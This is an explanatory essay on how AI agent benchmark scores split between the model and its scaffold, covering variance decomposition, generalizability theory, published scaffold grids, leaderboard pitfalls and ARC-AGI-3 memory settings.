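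**Measuring at the ceiling or the floor.** A model that already passes 97% of tasks can gain at most 3 points, however good the advice is. An evaluator who finds no effect there learns very little about the strategy. A pilot with the interface-only prompt can identify tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, where advice can help. The main experiment needs new interface-only runs on those tasks, because some of the pilot's failures were bad luck and the model will pass more of the failed tasks on a second attempt, even without advice.

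Faulty tasks can make a strategy's effect look smaller than it is. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty airline tasks, the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This was 10.4 of 50 tasks before the removal and 10 of 25 after, so agents had reliably passed almost none of the faulty ones. If strategy text produced a 10-point gain on the sound tasks and none on the faulty ones, the gain on the full benchmark would be only 5 points. Before starting, the evaluator should therefore inspect any task that nearly every model fails, particularly if stronger models fail it more often than weaker ones.

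## Separating model, scaffold and interaction across many runs

Comparing prompts on one model shows how a passage of advice affects that model's performance. Many published evaluations run several models in each of several scaffolds. The scores can show how much performance changes with the model, how much it changes with the scaffold, and whether some scaffolds suit some models better than others.

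### A two-by-two example

An evaluator runs two more hypothetical models, C and D, in the same scaffold, with and without strategy text, and records the percentage of tasks each model passes.

| | Without strategy text | With strategy text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 40 | 58 | 49 |
| Model D | 55 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Average | 47.5 | 58 | 52.75 |

D leads by 15 points without the strategy text, and the lead vanishes with it. C gains 18 points from the text and D gains 3. The difference between those gains, calculated like the differential boost for exam accommodations, is the interaction contrast:

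(58 − 40) − (58 − 55) = 15 points.

A contrast of zero would have meant that the text helped both models equally.

The evaluator can also divide up the variation between the four scores. The overall average is 52.75. D's average is 3.75 points above it and C's is 3.75 below, so the model effects are +3.75 and −3.75. The scaffold effects, calculated from the column averages, are +5.25 and −5.25. Adding the effects for C without strategy text predicts a score of 52.75 − 3.75 − 5.25 = 43.75. C actually scored 40, so 3.75 points are left over. The other three cells have leftovers of the same size, two of them positive, and these leftovers are the interaction. Squaring each kind of effect and adding it up over the four cells gives:

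- model: 4 × 3.75² = 56.25
- scaffold: 4 × 5.25² = 110.25
- interaction: 4 × 3.75² = 56.25

The total is 222.75, so the model accounts for about 25% of the variation between cells, the scaffold for 50% and the interaction for 25%. Squaring exaggerates differences in size, so the scaffold's share is twice the model's even though the gap between the scaffolds' averages is only 1.4 times the gap between the models' averages.

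Reporting the scaffold's effect as 10.5 points, the difference between the column averages, would misstate the gain for both models. That figure is 7.5 points too low for C and 7.5 too high for D, and it would change if the evaluator added a third model. It also can't be used to recover unaided scores. Someone who had only the scores with strategy text and subtracted 10.5 from each would estimate that both models score 47.5 unaided, when D is well ahead.

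It is also easy to read too much into the contrast. If each cell came from 100 separate tasks, the contrast would have a standard error of about 10 points, so a contrast of 15 points could be due to chance.

### Generalizability theory

A real grid includes many tasks as well as several models and scaffolds. The score from one run on one task is then

*Y* = μ + *M* + *S* + *T* + *MS* + *MT* + *ST* + *e*.

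Here μ is the overall average, and *M*, *S* and *T* are the amounts by which this model, scaffold and task raise or lower the score. *MS* is the interaction between model and scaffold. *MT* covers models that are unusually good or bad at particular tasks, and *ST* does the same for scaffolds. The last term, *e*, is run-to-run noise plus any effect specific to one combination of model, scaffold and task, unless the evaluator runs that combination more than once.

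The approach comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational and psychological tests. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner, and the theory provides a way to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from each. The evaluator then decides what the marks are supposed to rank, and any other variation that could change the ranking counts as error.

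Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to agents. For a team buying a finished agent, a good match between model and scaffold is part of what the score should measure. For someone ranking models, the same match is error, because the advantage may disappear in another scaffold. The reliability of a ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

*V*<sub>M</sub> / (*V*<sub>M</sub> + *V*<sub>MT</sub>/*n*<sub>T</sub> + *V*<sub>MS</sub>/*n*<sub>S</sub> + *V*<sub>e</sub>/(*n*<sub>T</sub>*n*<sub>S</sub>)),

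where each *V* is the variance of one term, *n*<sub>T</sub> is the number of tasks and *n*<sub>S</sub> the number of scaffolds. *S* and *T* don't appear on their own because a scaffold or task that helps every model equally leaves their order unchanged.

Adding tasks shrinks two of the error terms but doesn't change *V*<sub>MS</sub>/*n*<sub>S</sub>. If *V*<sub>MS</sub> is as large as *V*<sub>M</sub>, the reliability with one scaffold can't rise above 0.5, however many tasks the evaluator adds. Four scaffolds would raise that limit to 0.8.

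Hardy and colleagues took most of their data from a public collection of agent results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) started the collection with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. By the time of the reliability analysis, the collection had 29,923 runs across 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with a model at two levels of reasoning effort counted as two models. Since each run either passes or fails, the analysis applies the equation to the log-odds of passing.

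Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs were very reliable (0.94 to 0.99, depending on the benchmark), but rankings of models were much less reliable (0.15 to 0.84). Model rankings were least reliable on Online Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark that already has 300 tasks. Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise their reliability there only from 0.148 to 0.153, and by no more than 0.10 on any benchmark.

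The values are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree, and got 0.15 for Online Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from almost 0 to 0.58. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the theory to safety tests with four scaffolds and four benchmarks. It reported a reliability of 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, which rules out very little. The formula is a stronger reason than these estimates to test models in more than one scaffold.

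Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks also helps if the claim is about agentic work in general, but not if it is only about software repair. Hardy and colleagues project that the same number of tasks would give a reliability of about 0.44 on one benchmark and 0.75 across nine.

### The split depends on the grid

Estimates of how much the scaffold matters vary widely among studies that run every model in every scaffold. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues ran each of five open-weight models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times per task, for a total of 8,025 runs. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

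A smaller grid gave almost the opposite result. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each.

| Model | Minimal scaffold (%) | Improved scaffold (%) | Full scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

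By the same split as for the scores of C and D, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation in these nine averages, the model for 3%, and the interaction, which here includes noise, for 9%.

Much of the contrast with *MedicalHarness* comes from the choice of models and scaffolds in the grid. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a public coding leaderboard, so there was little difference between models to find, but they built scaffolds that differed a lot. The minimal one doesn't retry failed tool calls, while the full one has the agent check every step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. These choices suit their claim, which is about long tasks and models of similar strength. But the 88% figure applies to these nine cells, and adding one much weaker model would lower it considerably.

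The order of two models changed in six of the nine possible comparisons between scaffolds. Some of these reversals are weakly supported. For example, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold by half a percentage point, which is one extra pass in 200 runs.

#### The same models and scaffolds on different benchmarks

The benchmark matters as well. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues compared four general-purpose scaffolds (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents) on six benchmarks, with four attempts at every task. Their main analysis covers 35,472 attempts by three models. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, could run on only four of the benchmarks because the others need images. Applying the two-by-two method to the average scores on those four benchmarks gives these shares:

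| Benchmark | Kind of task | Model (%) | Scaffold (%) | Interaction and noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | Conversations with customers | 86 | 3 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 58 | 13 | 29 |
| SWE-bench-45 | Software repair | 34 | 34 | 32 |
| LOCA-Bench | Planning with long histories | 9 | 67 | 23 |

The choice of models and scaffolds can't explain these differences, because all 16 pairings ran on every benchmark in the table. A plausible reason is that LOCA-Bench relies heavily on the scaffold to handle long histories, while VitaBench conversations rely on the scaffold less. *MedicalHarness* is consistent with this explanation, since the scaffold and interaction together accounted for 40% of the variation on finding facts in long patient histories, compared with 24% on average.

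A single model-scaffold pairing can also account for much of the variation in a grid. On LOCA-Bench, MiniMax M3 scored 87.0% in Codex CLI and between 12.7% and 24.0% in the other three scaffolds. That pairing contributes more than half of the total squared variation, although Codex CLI was also the best scaffold for the other three models.

On SWE-bench-45, which model wins depends on the scaffold. MiniMax M3 beat DeepSeek 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode but lost 30.6% to 36.1% in Codex CLI. DeepSeek scored between 31% and 36% in every scaffold, so nearly all of the change came from MiniMax's score.

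### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

Jason Starace (2026) set out the hypothesis for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts per question for each combination of model and scaffold, and completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs.

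One scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. In another, the model plays three roles: a planner, an actor that does the work and a rater that reviews it. In the last, the model writes a full plan before it gets any tools, then carries it out. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, leaving out runs that a software fault stopped.

| Model | Easier questions (points) | Harder questions (points) |
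|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction held for the Claude family on the easier questions but failed on the harder ones. There, Opus, the strongest Claude model in the study, had the largest difference of all, answering 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the scaffolds affected all five models equally (*p* < 0.0001).

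The 28-point figure depends on how the analysis treats the broken runs. Anthropic's service returned an error code that the test software couldn't read, mostly when Opus and Sonnet were using the two planning scaffolds. If these runs count as wrong answers, the difference for Opus falls to 14 points. Counting them as wrong understates how well the planning scaffolds performed, but leaving them out may overstate it if the errors were more common on difficult questions. The small differences in the table also need caution, because each is the best of three noisy scores minus the worst, and noise alone would make that positive.

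The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor et al.) also suggests that the best scaffold depends on the model family. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct.

### Unfinished runs, budgets and computing resources

An agent that finds the right answer but never submits it usually gets the same score as one that found nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how often agents submitted an answer separately from how well they scored, on two of their four kinds of task. Most of the scaffold effect on these tasks came from whether the agent submitted an answer at all. For the same model, the share of runs with an answer differed between scaffolds by up to 54 percentage points, while scores on the questions that every scaffold answered usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

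*When Agents Fail* reports an extreme case, in which MiniMax M3 scored 36.4 out of 100 in Codex CLI on AgentSkillOS, a benchmark where agents choose skills and produce files. Only about a third of its runs ended normally with output the scorer could mark, and those averaged about 95. The runs that finished may have been on easier tasks, so 95 may overstate what the model would score if every run finished. Still, 36.4 is clearly a poor measure of how well the model can do the work.

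A model can finish its runs properly and still do the work badly. On ClawMark, which simulates office work over several days, Kimi K2.7 finished every run in Codex CLI and scored 12.0. In OpenCode it finished 88% and scored 70.4. An evaluator needs both the completion rate and the score to distinguish finishing a run from doing the task well.

Limits on time and text can create differences of the same kind. In *MedicalHarness*, the ZeroClaw scaffold reached its one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations with Qwen3.6. The same study shows that a component's value can depend on the token budget. When the models had their full context windows, the scaffolds summarized old history in only 2% to 5% of runs, so summaries could hardly affect the average. With input capped at 65,536 tokens, Qwen3.6 completed 44% of the browser tasks with summaries and about 5% without them, because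 the unsummarized history exceeded the cap.

An agent's score can depend on the computer it runs on, because a program that compiles in two minutes on a fast machine may hit the time limit on a slow one. The official rules for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Guo and colleagues describe, therefore forbid entrants from changing the time limits or the amount of processing power, memory and storage allowed. The rules also require five attempts per task.

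Evaluators have less control over the computers that run the model. Epoch AI tested several open models through different hosting companies and found that some hosts returned empty or cut-off replies, or refused requests because of rate limits. Failed requests counted as wrong answers. MiniMax, the company behind M3, reported a 23-percentage-point difference on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one. An evaluator who changes the interface along with the scaffold could easily credit the scaffold with such a gain.

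#### Similar scores at very different prices

Pass rates can also hide large differences between scaffolds. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three coding scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus passes (%) | MiniMax M2.5 passes (%) | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
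|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 38 | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50 | 46 | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 46 | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For a given model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, and one task is worth 2 points. Splitting the variation among the six pass rates attributes 54% to the model, 34% to the scaffold and 12% to the interaction. These percentages mean very little, because they add up to 100% however small the total variation is, and here the pass rates vary less than six separate samples of 50 tasks would vary by chance alone.

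OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but the true ratio may be smaller. Goose's figure for Qwen works out at roughly 750 tokens per step, which seems too low for a model that rereads a growing history each time, and Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds may count tokens differently. Goose and OpenHands-SDK also had to stop after 40 steps, while OpenCode could continue until the 15-minute limit that applied to all three. But most OpenCode runs used fewer than 40 steps, so the extra steps can't explain a gap of this size.

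### Comparisons taken from leaderboards

Grids are expensive to run, and much of the evidence people quote about scaffolds comes from leaderboards instead. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point gap is almost twice the 4.9 points that separated the six leading models in the standard scaffold. Zhang and colleagues, who took these figures from a leaderboard run by the company Morph, say that the tools, context handling and execution environment all changed between the two results. Any of these changes could have produced the gap. Epoch AI reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified differed between scaffolds by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

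Leaderboard entries can be impossible to check. ForgeCode, the scaffold that gave Opus 4.6 its highest score on Terminal-Bench 2, was listed at 81.8% when *Meta-Harness* (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the result from the published code. This suggests that the entry relied on something unreleased.

Statistical methods can estimate separate model and scaffold effects even when a leaderboard lacks many of the possible pairings. *How good is your harness?* does this for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and finds that choosing the best scaffold matters about as much as choosing the best model. Similarly, in Claw-SWE-Bench, a more controlled test that *Doc2Harness* (2026) summarizes, changing the scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and changing the model moved them by 29.4.

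Entrants choose which models to pair with their scaffolds. A team that has spent months adapting its scaffold to Opus will probably submit it with Opus, and may never submit it with a model it suits badly. The missing pairings are therefore likely to perform worse than the submitted ones, and an analysis that estimates them from the submitted scores would make the scaffold look better than it is. Any claimed gain also depends on the baseline scaffold, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues note about their own estimates of scaffold effects.

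### Strategy, tools or memory?

The scaffolds in the grid for C and D differed only in strategy text, so the evaluator could attribute the scaffold effect to that text. Most of the published grids swap whole scaffolds. Their *S* and *MS* terms combine the effects of prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules, and further analysis cannot separate these effects if the components always change together.

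Starace's experiment shows how hard it is to separate the effect of planning from the effect of tools. The two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had a web browser and no editor. For Opus, both planning scaffolds beat ReAct by similar amounts (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds), even though they organise the work quite differently. The gain may come from having a plan, which both scaffolds prompt the model to make, or equally from the tools they share. Only the comparison between the two planning scaffolds avoids this problem, because their tools are the same.

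The same doubt applies to the specialist scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The CORE-Bench scaffold has prompts that direct the agent towards reproduction tasks, and the SWE-bench one has a custom interface for editing code. The advantage could therefore come from strategy text on CORE-Bench and from tools on SWE-bench.

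A scaffold's worked examples may even contain answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that the few-shot scaffold supplied with τ-bench included benchmark tasks among its examples, and dropped that scaffold from their analysis. The leaked examples were in the airline part. The leak doesn't affect the small τ-bench test described earlier, in which rankings changed with the scaffold, because that test used the retail part.

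Two studies that held the prompt constant, or nearly so, give conflicting and indirect evidence about the role of strategy. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds largely the same system prompt, with the same playbook for debugging, testing and other work, and found only small differences in pass rates. This is consistent with strategy text causing much of the usual difference between scaffolds. Claw-SWE-Bench also fixed the prompt but found a 27.4-point effect. The two studies used different scaffolds, models and tasks, so they can't settle the question.

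Switching off one scaffold component at a time comes closer to separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold for this purpose and found that removing its planning component cut GPT-OSS-120B's success on browser tasks from 18% to about zero, while Qwen3.6 did as well as before. But removing that component took away a tool for updating the plan, the instructions to use it, the reminders, and the display of the current plan on every turn. GPT-OSS-120B may have needed the advice to plan, or just somewhere to keep the plan.

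To measure the effect of strategy text, the evaluator has to make it a separate factor in the grid. Each model would run in each scaffold with and without the strategy text, while the interface help, tools, memory and budget stay the same. Three models and two scaffolds would need 12 cells instead of six. The evaluator could then estimate how much the text helps each model, and whether that help depends on the scaffold.

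## ARC-AGI-3: the same models with different kinds of help

The effects of strategy and memory are easier to tell apart on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, than in most comparisons of whole scaffolds. During 2026, different teams ran the same models on its games with almost no help, with a human-devised strategy, or with only a better memory of the game so far.

### Games without instructions

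Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things, starting with an easy first level. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, asked ten people to try each game and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

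The score depends on how many actions the player needs, as the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the agent's score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes all five in twice the human number of actions scores only 25%. Thinking and writing notes don't count as actions.

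ARC Prize wanted to test models on the same terms as people who come to its test centre with no tools and no briefing on how to win. It did not want the score to reflect how cleverly people had designed a system for this one benchmark. To show how far such design can go, it released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

The original prompt has five short sentences. In them, the model learns that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It must reply with an exact action. The last action in the reply takes effect, and the whole reply carries over to the next turn. Apart from the goal, the prompt contains only interface help.

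Given the sentence about carrying over, GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only "ACTION1", which left them no notes to read on the next turn. ARC Prize therefore announced a new prompt in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that explicitly tells models that context carries forward. This is still interface help, because a newcomer couldn't know what the scaffold keeps, but inviting a model to write notes also encourages a good working habit. ARC Prize didn't retest the six models it had already scored, which would have cost about $40,000, so the effect of the new wording is unknown.

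### A method that worked on one game

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without such a scaffold and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the Duke harness.

The first result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send valid moves well enough to win. With the bare prompt, it lacked either an approach or the means to carry it out. The Duke harness may have supplied both, since ARC Prize compares it to a later competition entry in which the model plays by writing and running Python code.

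ARC Prize also concludes that success with a specially engineered scaffold doesn't carry over from games its builders have seen to games they haven't. Neither BP35 nor TR87 was among the three games the researchers worked from. The help didn't carry over to BP35, but the 97.1% on TR87 is a success on a new game. ARC Prize chose these two games to illustrate a contrast, so they can't be used to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Even if it had picked them at random, one success in two would be compatible with any success rate from about 1% to 99%. The zero on BP35 could mean either that the method was wrong for that game or that Opus 4.6 failed to carry it out.

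Later scaffolds worked on many more games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public set with Schema, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's own scaffold.

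Part of that gain comes from second attempts. Whenever a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result. But reruns alone are unlikely to explain a gain of 82 points. A general method of investigation evidently helps on many games, but these games are public, so the result can't show how well Schema would do on games its builders couldn't have seen.

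People also disagree about what counts as a general method. On launch day, the company Symbolica published a high-scoring scaffold that its makers said wasn't specific to the benchmark. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied in lairv's discussion thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

### OpenAI changes the memory

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished *Pokémon FireRed*. The company examined some of the runs and published its explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

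The model reasons privately before it replies, and ARC Prize's scaffold discarded that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. If it worked out what a lever did on move 20 but didn't write it down, it would have to work it out again on move 21. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

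OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning from one action to the next and turned on compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Neither setting contains advice about playing games, and OpenAI already used both in its own products. The results therefore show that a model can score far below its best for reasons other than a lack of strategy advice. They don't show how much each setting contributed, because OpenAI reports no score with only one turned on.

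The gain is also specific to the public set. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the 30.2% as an official score, which means it comes from the semi-private games. In ARC Prize's own scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on one set and 7.8% on the other.

Scores on the public and semi-private games can't be reliably converted into each other. ARC Prize's launch paper describes the public games as easier, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them and 1.5% on the semi-private games. But the November 2026 version of ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as harder, with lower scores expected on them.

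OpenAI recommended comparing models with retained reasoning and compaction because those settings best match how people use its products. ARC Prize defended its standard settings as fairer. The Decoder reports that Chollet then took a position between the two, ruling out scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepting general settings that a provider offers to every customer. He said that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he considered this acceptable as long as ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and costs.

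Chollet's rule excludes benchmark-specific advice, such as a method for exploring grid games. But it classifies help by who it was made for, and an evaluator also needs to know what the help does. A provider could offer every customer a general-purpose agent with the instruction "test one guess at a time" in its prompt. That agent would arguably satisfy the rule even though it supplies strategy.

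### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two scaffolds. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the provider designed to preserve the model's private reasoning and compact long histories. The scores below, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, cover only the semi-private games. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it replies.

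| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The best scores in the two scaffolds, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 35.9 points at max effort to 80.5 at low effort. The adapter runs were cheaper at every setting. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on the combinations of game and effort setting that it solved in both scaffolds, which include some public games.

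Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. The adapter scores, between 96.7% and 99.9%, leave too little room for a difference to appear, and ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the results don't show that reasoning is useless once a model has a good memory.

In the bottom row, the adapter raised the model's score by 61.5 points with effort set to none, even though the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain presumably came from how the adapter handled the visible history. A model that can't reason privately may reason in its reply instead, and the Standard harness keeps the reply. This could explain why Astra did better in that harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Repeated runs with each feature switched on separately would test both explanations.

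OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave Astra's score of 99.9% in its opening lines. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, then compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but about 40% of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

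### A way to play, or a memory

The hand-built scaffolds and the adapter both produced very high scores, but they took different decisions away from the model.

| Decision | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to investigate the game | Model | Model | People, who prescribe a method |
| What to keep from earlier thinking | Model, by writing notes | Provider's software | People, who have the model keep a program of the rules |
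| What the rules and the goal are | Model | Model | Model |

Schema's score can't show that GPT-5.6 Sol would think of treating a game like a physics experiment on its own, because people told it to. Astra's score with the adapter shows that the model can explore an unfamiliar game, find the rules and plan well without being told how.

A third set-up, PRO-LONG, let Astra run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because human testers could not run code. Astra wrote the programs itself, but an auditor would have to read PRO-LONG's prompt before also crediting Astra with the idea of writing them.

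Memory can also bring in discoveries made by other people or other models. Agno's *arc agi arcade* reports that a smaller model's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 37.33 to 96.42 when it could use notes written by a stronger model. The adapter, by contrast, preserves Astra's own observations and reasoning.

#### Does deciding what to remember belong to the test?

ARC Prize says the Standard harness provides all the information a model needs to solve each game, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. This view has some merit, because a player can't write useful notes without some idea of which facts matter. Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes, which recorded, for example, how far to extend or shorten each coloured mechanism and in what order. Writing those notes required understanding the mechanisms, so their quality is evidence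 about the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

Real tasks also get too long for any model's context window, and the model or its scaffold then has to choose what to keep. A model that chooses badly has a real weakness, even if its provider sells a feature that hides it. The Standard harness gives every model the same interface, so no provider's memory features affect the comparison.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists four parts of the ability it tests: exploring, modelling the game, setting goals, and planning and carrying out the plan. Keeping a written record isn't one of them, which is one argument against removing a model's earlier reasoning. Human testers don't lose every unspoken thought after each move, and someone who did would probably need far more moves. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it may test how well they cope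 with an unfamiliar handicap.

The comparison with humans only partly supports using the adapter. People forget things and had no scratch pad, while a model with preserved reasoning and a long context can reread thousands of words exactly. Neither scaffold reproduces the conditions in the test centre.

The adapter gives better evidence for a claim about discovering how an unfamiliar game works. Astra's 99.9% with the adapter shows that it could work out the rules of these games, so its 62.7% in the Standard harness reflects the extra difficulty of doing so while passing notes to itself. That difficulty is part of the test if the claim is about managing with a minimal memory that is the same for every model, and 62.7% is then the right figure. ARC Prize similarly describes the two scaffolds as ways to answer different questions, close to the shared-interface and best-prepared claims set out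 earlier, and decided in September to publish both scores with labels.

The boundary between model and scaffold may keep moving. ARC Prize predicted at launch that the best general ideas from scaffolds would end up inside the products that companies sell as models. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Memory management seems to be moving into these products too.

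### Results since September

In the November version of its testing policy, ARC Prize keeps both scaffolds and promises to report their results separately. The policy still limits each run to $10,000, although every Astra run in the table above cost more. ARC Prize's overview page, *Results*, is harder to interpret because it gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model without naming the scaffold, so GPT-5.6's 7.78% appears in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%.

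*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives newer scores for both scaffolds. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.2's score from ARC Prize's overview. This score presumably comes from the adapter, because it is much higher than the model's Standard score.

| Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 (scaffold not named) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
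| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Only the Standard harness still separates the leading models clearly. The three models' scores are spread over 31 points there, with Fable 5.2 almost 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but are within 2.5 points of each other with the adapter. The differences in the Standard harness may come mostly from how well the models keep notes, since all three can evidently work out the games when they have a better memory.

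ARC Prize's competition on Kaggle has different rules, which allow scaffolds built for the benchmark. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a pruned and compressed open-weight model. Its agents test guesses with short batches of moves and keep confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. The system thus combines a playing strategy with a memory, and Frieder attributes its performance to a combination of many choices, including further training. The system's score can't be compared with either column of the table, because the model, the games and the computing limits all differ.

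## Reporting unaided and best-prepared scores

ARC Prize publishes two labelled scores for a model because one score can't show how well the model performs with both a minimal scaffold and a better one. Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities have mostly been interested in performance with the better scaffold.

Suppose a model could help somebody break into a power company's network, but only in a good scaffold. If the evaluators prompt it badly, they will miss the danger, and the developer may release the model without safeguards. If they overestimate the model, the developer may add unnecessary safeguards or delay the release. Missing the danger usually does much more harm, and nobody can undo the mistake once the public has copies of the model.

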